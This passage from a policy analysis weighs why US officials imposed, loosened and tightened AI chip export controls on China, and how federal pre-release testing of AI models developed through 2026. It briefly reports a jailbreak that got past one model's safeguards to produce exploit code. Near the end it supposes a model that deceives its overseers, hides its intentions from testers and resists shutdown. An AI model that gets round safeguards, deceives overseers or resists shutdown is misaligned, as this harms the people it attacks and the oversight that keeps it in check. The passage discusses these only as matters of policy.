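Cruz also wasn't consistent about the motive, and none of his charges depended on anyone having feared extinction. In July he wrote that AI companies were using borrowed staff to pursue an "anti-competitive agenda". In the September letter to Matheny he was mostly concerned with the censorship of conservatives. Late in the year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations, including the British Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

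Cruz's July letter includes a counterexample, citing reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had used the same law to fund associates in the White House science office, which was working on algorithmic discrimination. So a billionaire's money also helped staff an office with a civil-rights agenda that the people most worried about extinction tend to regard as a distraction.

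### Whether the money changed anyone's mind

Donors mostly look for people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged in its article on Buchanan. Suppose 20 analysts study chips and China, and half of them want export controls. A donor who wants controls pays for a think tank, which hires eight of the supporters and two of the opponents. Of the funded analysts, 80 percent want controls, compared with 20 percent of the unfunded ones, even though the donor changed no one's opinion.

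The money can still change policy. A new administration that recruits six people from the think tank can expect about five of them to want controls, compared with three if it picked six of the 20 at random. Funding gave people at CSET time to write, an office in Washington and colleagues who would later hire them. Four of the main advocates of the chip controls came from this one new think tank, so I doubt the controls would have taken the same form without Open Philanthropy.

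The example leaves out the important fact that Open Philanthropy chose people for their attention to AI's risks and, by its own account, was wary of the race for superiority. Its choice of staff is therefore some evidence that they worried about accidents, but much weaker evidence that this worry led them to want chip controls. The evidence is especially weak for Chhabra, who published his argument about China at Brookings only a month after the grant.

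Grants may also change what an institution studies, even when nobody there changes their beliefs. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe their subjects as catastrophic to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre answered that its work on large-scale biological threats had begun long before it received its first grant from the donor in 2016. Other researchers would criticise Open Philanthropy's influence only anonymously because they depended on its money. But Connell's complaint is about biosecurity research at Johns Hopkins, and nobody has produced a similar account from CSET about export controls.

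Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, Lazzaro reported, though that total covers every subject they lobbied on, not just AI. Nvidia unsuccessfully fought the chip controls that year.

### Jobs after government

Chhabra's present job at Anthropic does not show what his motives were in 2022. The company had good reason to hire an architect of a policy it supports, whether he had wanted to keep China's army behind or to prevent extinction. Anthropic also cites both concerns in its own case for the controls.

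Chhabra could not have planned on a job at Anthropic when he first took up the subject, because he recommended that allies coordinate their exports of AI chips in February 2020, about a year before the company opened. An official's later job would matter more if the official had changed position in office to suit a future employer, or had discussed a job while the rule was still under negotiation. Neither Cruz nor the Washington Examiner alleges either.

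Most of Biden's senior AI staff took jobs at universities and think tanks, according to Pirate Wires. Buchanan returned to teaching, at Johns Hopkins, and Khan joined the Institute for Progress, a think tank focused on innovation. Kelly, who had worked on the order's protections for workers and consumers, joined Anthropic, as did Chhabra.

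## What each explanation predicted, and what happened to the chip controls

By the end of January 2025 the team behind the chip controls had left the White House. The new president had a reputation as a China hawk, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, later accused effective altruists of manufacturing public fear of the technology. So the rivalry with China continued after many of the people with ties to effective altruism had left.

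### What a hostile successor should have done

If rivalry with China was enough to produce the chip controls, new officials who felt the same rivalry had the same reason to keep them or go further, but much less reason to keep the safety rules, which mostly burdened American companies. If the controls depended on people who feared extinction, hardly anyone left in office would have wanted to defend either policy. If the combined explanation is right, both policies came from a forecast about AI, and their survival would depend on whether the new officials believed that forecast.

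| Explanation | Chip controls on China | Domestic safety rules | What would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Stay or tighten | Go | A committed China hawk lifts the chip controls |
| Existential risk | Fade | Fade | Critics of effective altruism choose to tighten the chip controls |
| Combined, if the new officials expect AGI soon | Stay or tighten | Some testing stays | They tighten the chip controls but end all testing |
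| Combined, if they think AGI is far off | Loosen | Go | They tighten both anyway |

The competition explanation and a combined explanation in which the new officials expect AGI soon both predict that the chip controls stay, so the controls don't distinguish between them. The controls also don't distinguish the existential-risk explanation from a combined explanation in which the new officials doubt AGI. The safety rules don't help with this second pair either, so one would have to know what the officials believed.

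The competition prediction also assumes that the successor really is tough on China. A president who preferred a trade deal to a technological lead might lift the controls even if rivalry had been Biden's only reason for imposing them.

### Forecasts made before January 2025

Anyone can make an explanation fit once they know the result, so predictions recorded in advance deserve more weight. There are few of them, and the clearest came from people who based their reasoning on rivalry with China.

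The Verge reports that Jake Sullivan told Bloomberg in January 2025 that technology executives "by and large" accepted the need for export controls. He said he wasn't worried that Trump would cut deals with them to loosen the restrictions, but he was proved wrong within six months. The same month, Greg Allen told Time that the new administration would quite likely find the AI Diffusion Framework appealing, a forecast that failed within four months.

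Sullivan's later account is more hedged. In March 2026 he told The Wire China that he had expected Trump to sustain the technology restrictions because Trump's first administration had started them. But he also recalled thinking that relations with China were "deeply unpredictable" and that Trump might seek a grand bargain. Two months earlier, he had told The Verge that leaving a rollback out of the 2022 Situation Room exercise was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

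In December 2024, Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, argued that Trump's decision to keep or cancel the export controls would show whether he wanted to stand up to China. Smith did not forecast which Trump would choose. In the passage, which he quotes in *America's chip export controls are working*, he called the controls "pretty much a pure test of Trump's China policy" because Trump could cancel them without Congress and would probably face little popular backlash, since few voters followed the subject.

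Smith thought Trump's decision would be evidence of Trump's own motives, but drew no conclusion from it about why Biden's officials had written the rules.

Before 2025, no one made a comparably well-known forecast that the chip controls would fade because effective altruists had left, or that the controls' fate would depend on how soon the new officials expected AGI. Those rows of the table follow from the explanations, but anyone who fills them in now already knows what happened. The competition explanation can also be reinterpreted to fit what happened. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and on that view selling chips to China is a way of competing. If rivalry can explain both a ban on sales and the end of the ban, it doesn't predict either one. Sullivan and Allen, at least, took rivalry to mean that the restrictions would last.

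### Two sets of rules with different fates

Since January 2025 the government has changed two sets of chip rules that news reports sometimes confuse. The October 2022 controls, as later amended, restrict what China can buy. The AI Diffusion Framework would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia learns that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter on China |
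| 13 May 2025 | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stops enforcement of the Diffusion Framework | Worldwide quotas gone, China controls unchanged |
| July 2025 | The administration tells Nvidia that H20 sales can resume | Looser on China |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends a rule on affiliates of listed companies for a year | Looser on China |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the H200 | Looser on China |
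| 15 January 2026 | BIS writes the H200 decision into its regulations | Looser on China |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS reminds exporters that Chinese companies' foreign branches need licences | An existing rule restated |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and deletes most of the Diffusion Framework | Tighter on China |

BIS announced that it was withdrawing the framework two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau said the framework would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But it promised to keep American technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", and on the same day it warned about using Huawei's AI chips and letting American chips train Chinese models.

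So a company in Poland, which would have come under a quota, could keep buying Nvidia's H100 freely. A company in Shanghai still couldn't buy one, and its Singapore branch also needed a licence, under a requirement dating from November 2023. Exporters evidently found this confusing, because BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to say that the requirement still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients that the pause in enforcing the framework had never covered the requirement.

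The framework's fate is therefore weak evidence about the ban on selling advanced chips to China, but it suggests that a rule useful against China could fail if it also angered allies and American companies.

### The H20, restricted and released

The first move on China went in the direction the competition explanation predicts. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 limits, and Biden left office without closing the gap. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer. The H20's fast links to memory and to other chips made that risk plausible.

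The Institute for Progress, the think tank that Saif Khan joined after leaving government, had argued for this restriction. It said that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was training a large model at a site equipped with H20s, and that this probably violated the 2022 supercomputer rule. But the Trump administration made the decision. It had no obligation to the officials who drafted Biden's controls, and it restricted the H20 more tightly than they had.

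Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Smith instead describes a rumoured sale that the administration backed away from when hawks objected. The official assurance to Nvidia shows that the sale was more than a rumour, whatever happened to the shipments afterwards.

The government changed its mind between April and July, and that change matters more for the argument than either decision. The rivalry with China continued, and effective altruists had no more influence in April than in July, so the departure of people who feared extinction probably didn't cause the change.

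### The H200

The H200 was a much larger concession. It has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its total processing performance is also about 15,800. That is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the level at which BIS had required licences since 2023. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, with the US government taking 25 percent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

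BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers still needed a licence, but BIS would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS gives as an example alongside the H200, has a total processing performance of about 20,900. The government seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips, whereas under Biden Nvidia had designed chips to fit under the limits.

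The seller also had to meet several conditions:

- Exports could not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to check the chips' performance before they left the country.
- The buyer had to screen remote users, and the seller had to list those based in China or several other countries.

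BIS said these conditions would stop China's computing capability from exceeding America's. That is an argument about rivalry, though its goal is much looser than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". BIS also said the rule was needed to maintain American "technological superiority", the same kind of reason it had once given for tightening controls. The preamble doesn't mention AGI or uncontrolled AI. Since officials used nearly the same language to loosen the controls as to tighten them, the language can't show which motive drove the policy.

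Shipments were slow to follow. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Trump administration had not been holding the chips back. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July more Chinese buyers had licences, but governments on both sides were still scrutinising deliveries.

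China was also deciding case by case what to let in. The first deliveries to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That many chips have a combined processing performance of

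100,000 × 15,800 = 1.58 billion,

twice the 790 million that Biden's framework would have allotted to a typical middle-tier country for three years. A single Chinese company could thus have received more computing power than the previous administration had planned to allow Poland.

Licences are a better measure of what American officials wanted than shipments, because shipments also depended on Beijing and Nvidia. Judged by shipments, the chip ban appeared to be holding in July 2026.

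### The tightening of November 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company then stopped these sales, although it still had the government's permission. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

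On 16 November BIS issued a rule to close a gap that critics had complained about for years. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, in force from 19 November, works like this:

1. The seller asks whether the chips will go to a data centre that provides computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.
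2. It adds up the processing performance that the centre provides to those customers, counting linked data centres together.
3. If the total exceeds 12 million and the seller knows it, the sale needs a licence, wherever the data centre is.

The new limit of twelve million equals about 760 H100s, so a large data centre in Malaysia could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company but not 800. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that Biden's officials treated as the frontier. The limit therefore restricts much ordinary commercial AI as well as the training of leading models. BIS may have set it low so that Chinese customers couldn't assemble a large training run from many small rentals. BIS thinks chips are especially likely to leak to China from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it now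 requires licences for sales to those countries too, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers.

The same rule formally deleted most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights. But BIS kept the framework's worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which it needs to restrict chips made abroad.

Rivalry with China is the obvious explanation for the new rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called China "our foremost enemy" and said the rule would protect America's lead in the AI race. A scandal also partly explains the timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang affair.

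A department's position on China can change with the people who run it. The Treasury resisted the chip controls in 2022. But in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was now complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

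The words "super intelligence" in the bureau's announcement are almost worthless as evidence that officials now believed in AGI, because Trump had ordered the government in September to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump said in December that he preferred the new name because the technology is "not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be too super and that people had to be a little careful, but this remark does not amount to a theory of AI risk.

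### Why Trump loosened the controls

Nvidia's lobbying is the simplest explanation for the H200 decision. Huang gradually won Trump over during 2025, according to The Verge, and in April 2026 he was still arguing publicly that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Sullivan pointed out in January 2026 that Nvidia had also warned of heavy losses when the controls began in 2022. The company was worth less than $400 billion then and trillions three years later, with the controls still in place. Sullivan thought Nvidia wanted access to the Chinese market because Google and Amazon had begun to make their own AI chips, so its largest American customers might buy less. If he is right, the company's motive grew stronger after 2022, and a reversal in 2025 is weak evidence of how Biden's officials had reasoned.

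China had also retaliated by threatening to withhold rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. It dominates their processing. Sullivan told The Wire China that his team had expected some retaliation for the chip controls, and that China's response at the time, limits on metals such as gallium and germanium, was "quite manageable". He blamed Trump's 145 percent tariffs for provoking a harsher response. Sullivan was defending his own record, but the suspension of the affiliates rule fits his account. BIS announced it in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) soon after Trump reached a trade truce with Xi Jinping.

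Trump's fondness for deals probably mattered too. Sullivan says Trump sees China in economic terms and that competition over technology doesn't register with him. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump left for Asia on the day the remote-access rule came out, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump is also treating the chips partly as something to sell, since he takes a quarter of the price of each one.

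Only the last of the likely causes, that some of Trump's advisers doubted AGI was near, bears directly on the combined explanation. In August 2025, between the H20 reversal and the H200 approval, Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had turned out wrong. An official who believes that has less to fear from selling chips, since a rival's extra computing power wouldn't be decisive. The government tightened the chip rules in late 2026, after AI had become far more capable and federal model testing had returned, which is roughly what the combined explanation would predict.

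However, forecasts about AGI match the policy changes only loosely. Sacks also had a commercial argument for the sales that applied whether or not AGI was near, and the smuggling scandal gave the administration a separate reason to tighten the controls. There is no sign that Trump changed policy because someone changed his mind about AGI.

### How far one reversal should shift belief

Some invented probabilities show why these other causes matter. Suppose someone begins by giving the competition explanation a 50 percent chance of being right, the combined explanation 35 percent and the existential-risk explanation 15 percent. If the original motives alone decided a policy's fate, a reversal like the H200 approval might have had a 10 percent chance under the competition explanation, 30 percent under the combined one and 60 percent under the existential-risk one. The revised probability of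 the competition explanation would then be

(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 0.05 / 0.245 = 20 percent.

That is a large change from one event, but the calculation leaves out lobbying, rare earths and the president's wish for a deal. Suppose these pressures had a 50 percent chance of producing the reversal by themselves, whatever had motivated Biden's officials. If b is the chance from motives alone and q the chance from outside pressures, the overall chance of a reversal is

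q + (1 − q) × b.

For the competition explanation this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55 percent.

| Explanation | Starting belief | Chance of reversal, motives only | Revised belief | Chance of reversal, with outside pressures | Revised belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 50% | 10% | 20% | 55% | 44% |
| Combined | 35% | 30% | 43% | 65% | 37% |
| Existential risk | 15% | 60% | 37% | 80% | 19% |

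Once we account for outside pressures, the same event lowers belief in the competition explanation by 6 percentage points instead of 30. The higher q is, the less we learn from a reversal, and if the pressures were certain to produce one, we would learn nothing from it. The real q was probably higher than one half, given how quickly the administration changed course on the H20. The tightening of November 2026 should raise belief in the competition explanation only slightly, because a scandal, which is also an outside pressure, helped cause it.

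### What survival can prove

The core of the chip controls survived under people who despised effective altruism. After nearly two years, Nvidia's best chips were still off limits to China, and Morrison Foerster describes the trend since October 2022 as expansion "in fits and starts". A policy's survival mainly shows that somebody powerful still wants it or that nobody has bothered to end it, so effective altruism could still have been behind the controls.

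The ban on selling China the most advanced lithography machines suggests that a policy's survival doesn't reveal why it was adopted. Trump's first administration secured the ban when officials were worried about Huawei and China's chip industry, and there is little sign that they were thinking about AI compute in 2019. Biden's team kept the ban and came to value it because it also limited how much AI computing power China could build.

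New restrictions are better evidence of official support than old ones that remain in force, because inertia can keep a rule in place after its supporters have gone. The H20 restriction and the remote-access rule both needed officials willing to write them and defend them against Nvidia. This counts against the strong version of the existential-risk explanation, in which only people afraid of extinction would have wanted such controls. It barely affects the weaker claim that some of the original drafters had that fear.

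Republicans in Congress are also closer than Trump to the hawkish successor the table assumes. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chips, tracking chips after sale and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Sullivan says Trump's rollback stunned many Republicans. Legislators can be tougher than a president because they don't have to negotiate over rare earths, but their bills suggest that rivalry with China is now enough to sustain strict chip controls.

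Competition with China may not have been enough to produce the chip controls in 2022. By 2026 almost everyone in Washington had heard that computing power was central to AI, but a hawk in 2021 would have had to believe it before there was much proof. How hawks act on that belief today doesn't show whether they would have reached it without the small group that Biden brought into the White House.

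## What happened to federal safety testing after January 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration came close to ending Biden's domestic safety rules without writing new ones. In 2026 it set up its own system for examining AI models before release, and it forced an American company to withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks. If rivalry with China had been the only motive that counted in Washington, the administration should have had no reason to write new safety rules.

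### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so developers no longer had to report large training runs or the results of their safety tests. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the title of his order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions".

Voluntary testing continued. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI Safety Institute, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish results. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) that it had been working with the government on pre-release testing for "nearly two years", which puts the start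 in the summer of 2024, under Biden. Anthropic was repairing its relations with the administration at the time, so it had a reason to stress how well the two had cooperated.

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's complaint that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

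The mission changed less than the language did. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would look for foreign influence in rivals' AI systems. Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned the old institute the same three risks, along with models that act maliciously on their own or build other dangerous models. Lutnick's examples left out those last two. The word "demonstrable" also favours some risks over others, because it is much easier to show that a model helps with hacking than that a future model might escape human control.

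Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gives the group's view that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, opens with a race for global dominance but has a section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section for recognising that the most powerful systems might pose "novel national security risks in the near future". Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under the plan, CAISI was to examine such models with their developers because they might enable new cyberattacks or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. According to the law firm Steptoe, CAISI was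 also to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

Some research that AI safety advocates had long wanted also survived. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to the plan's support for work on interpretability (finding out why a model gives a particular answer), control and robustness, and argued that unpredictable AI was a security risk. Just Security noted with mild surprise that some safety advocates gave the plan qualified support.

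The compulsory reports had gone, but tests for hacking and weapons continued under the name of national security. Their survival would favour the combined explanation only if the new officials expected AGI soon, and Sacks publicly doubted a rapid take-off. The tests probably survived because they were voluntary and cheap, and covered dangers that almost any security official would recognise.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

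In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is remarkably good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations describes growing concern that such models could do this on their own in real-world software.

The change of policy was announced after Sacks had left, but his departure did not necessarily cause it. Reuters reported on 26 March that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee and would co-chair the president's science and technology council. He kept some influence. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, suggested in an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that Sacks may have won a delay to the new order on AI.

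*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited AI executives before abruptly postponing it. The final order gave the government 30 days with a new model, down from as many as 90 in the draft. Your AI Reference (2026), a small website and weak source, reports that the Council on Foreign Relations attributed the postponement to officials' fear that the draft would make the United States less competitive with China.

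If so, rivalry with China was an argument against testing. Sullivan later estimated the American lead at six months. By that estimate, a full 90-day wait for each new model would use up half of the lead, and a 30-day wait would use up a sixth. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can train its next model while the government examines the current one.

Trump signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

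1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, helps develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
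4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period instead as a wait before public release.

The order states that it does not create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

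### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how much it could do without a licensing system. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

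On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a specific company to get a licence, without public comment. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the ban covered Anthropic's own staff.

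This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Diffusion Framework's control on model weights had never taken effect. It was also far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Tech Policy Press explains that the weights stay on servers in the United States and only "access to capability" crosses the border. The House passed a remote-access bill in January that would have been unnecessary if existing law plainly covered such use.

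The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. It later ran its own tests and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. If those tests were sound, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from China.

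The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned the next day.

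In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside federal testers, and computing power for their research.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not a general move towards heavier regulation.

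OpenAI complied on 26 June but objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July, Axios reported, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

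In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system that no law established. He says OpenAI's consent meant little after it had watched the government shut down the models of its rival, Anthropic. That is plausible, but Axios reports that OpenAI had begun discussing the release with officials before the action against Anthropic.

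The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

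A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September. The records revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, the White House cyber office refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

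PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that some people in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

### How the 2026 arrangements compare with the 2023 order

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Directive to Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority over agencies; companies volunteer | Probably the Export Control Reform Act |
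| Trigger | Mainly computing power, until Commerce wrote more detailed conditions | Results of a classified test of cyber abilities | A report of one jailbreak |
| What companies must hand over | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Nothing, though they may offer the model itself | Nothing, but Anthropic had to cut off foreign users |
| Stated reason | Safe and reliable AI, for national defence | Securing computer systems, protecting American inventions, leading in AI | National security, without details |
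| Power to delay a release | None | None on paper | Yes, in effect |

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress did not pass any, so both presidents relied on laws written for other purposes. Biden used a law on industrial production to obtain information, while Trump's Commerce Department intervened much more strongly by using export law to take a product off the domestic market.

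The change of trigger from computing power to hacking ability reveals more about what officials feared. A compute threshold suits someone who expects dangers that nobody can yet measure, while a hacking test suits someone worried about a danger that testers have already seen. For example, a new model might take an enormous amount of computing power to train and hide its intentions from testers, but be mediocre at hacking. Its developer would have had to report it under the 2023 thresholds, but it would not qualify for examination under the 2026 order. A small, cheap model that breaks into computers better than almost any person could qualify under the 2026 order, though its developer would not have had to report it under the 2023 thresholds.

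Trump's 2026 order is closer to the voluntary agreements that NIST made with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden than to Biden's mandatory requirement. Biden's rule made companies submit the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's framework lets the government examine the model. The trade publication PPC Land's claim that the order "closely mirrors" the mandatory requirement is therefore misleading. However, Trump's officials gave much of the work NIST did under the voluntary agreements to a different part of government. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that intelligence and cyber-defence agencies now lead, while NIST plays a supporting role.

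### Why officials hostile to effective altruism began testing models

One reading of these events is that AI's capabilities create the demand for testing, whatever officials believe about effective altruism. The timing fits, because the president signed an order within two months of the appearance of a model that could break into software, and no group of effective altruists had taken over White House technology policy between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. By June, even Sacks, who had criticized the "Doomer Industrial Complex", was accusing Anthropic of putting a consumer product "over safety", though his earlier quarrel with the company may have made that argument easier for him.

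The motives may have been cyber defence and rivalry rather than fear of extinction. Trump's order refers to "America First" cybersecurity and global AI dominance but never mentions AI that escapes human control. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the policy as being about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety in general.

The two readings are compatible. Officials acted in 2026 because of the new capability, and they feared it would be used in cyberattacks. A capability creates demand for testing only if somebody in power considers it dangerous, and officials can worry about hackers breaking into a bank or a power station without accepting arguments about existential risk.

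The two explanations predict different responses to a danger unrelated to hacking. Suppose testers found that a new model could deceive its overseers and resist being switched off, but was no better than existing models at attacking computers. Officials would add this ability to their tests if dangerous capabilities of any kind create demand for testing, but would probably leave it to the companies if they cared only about cyber defence and rivalry. The contents of the classified test and the unpublished framework would be good evidence of which explanation is right, but they are secret. The "rogue model hacking incidents" that Conner mentioned in August would be a poor test because they involved both hacking and a loss of control.

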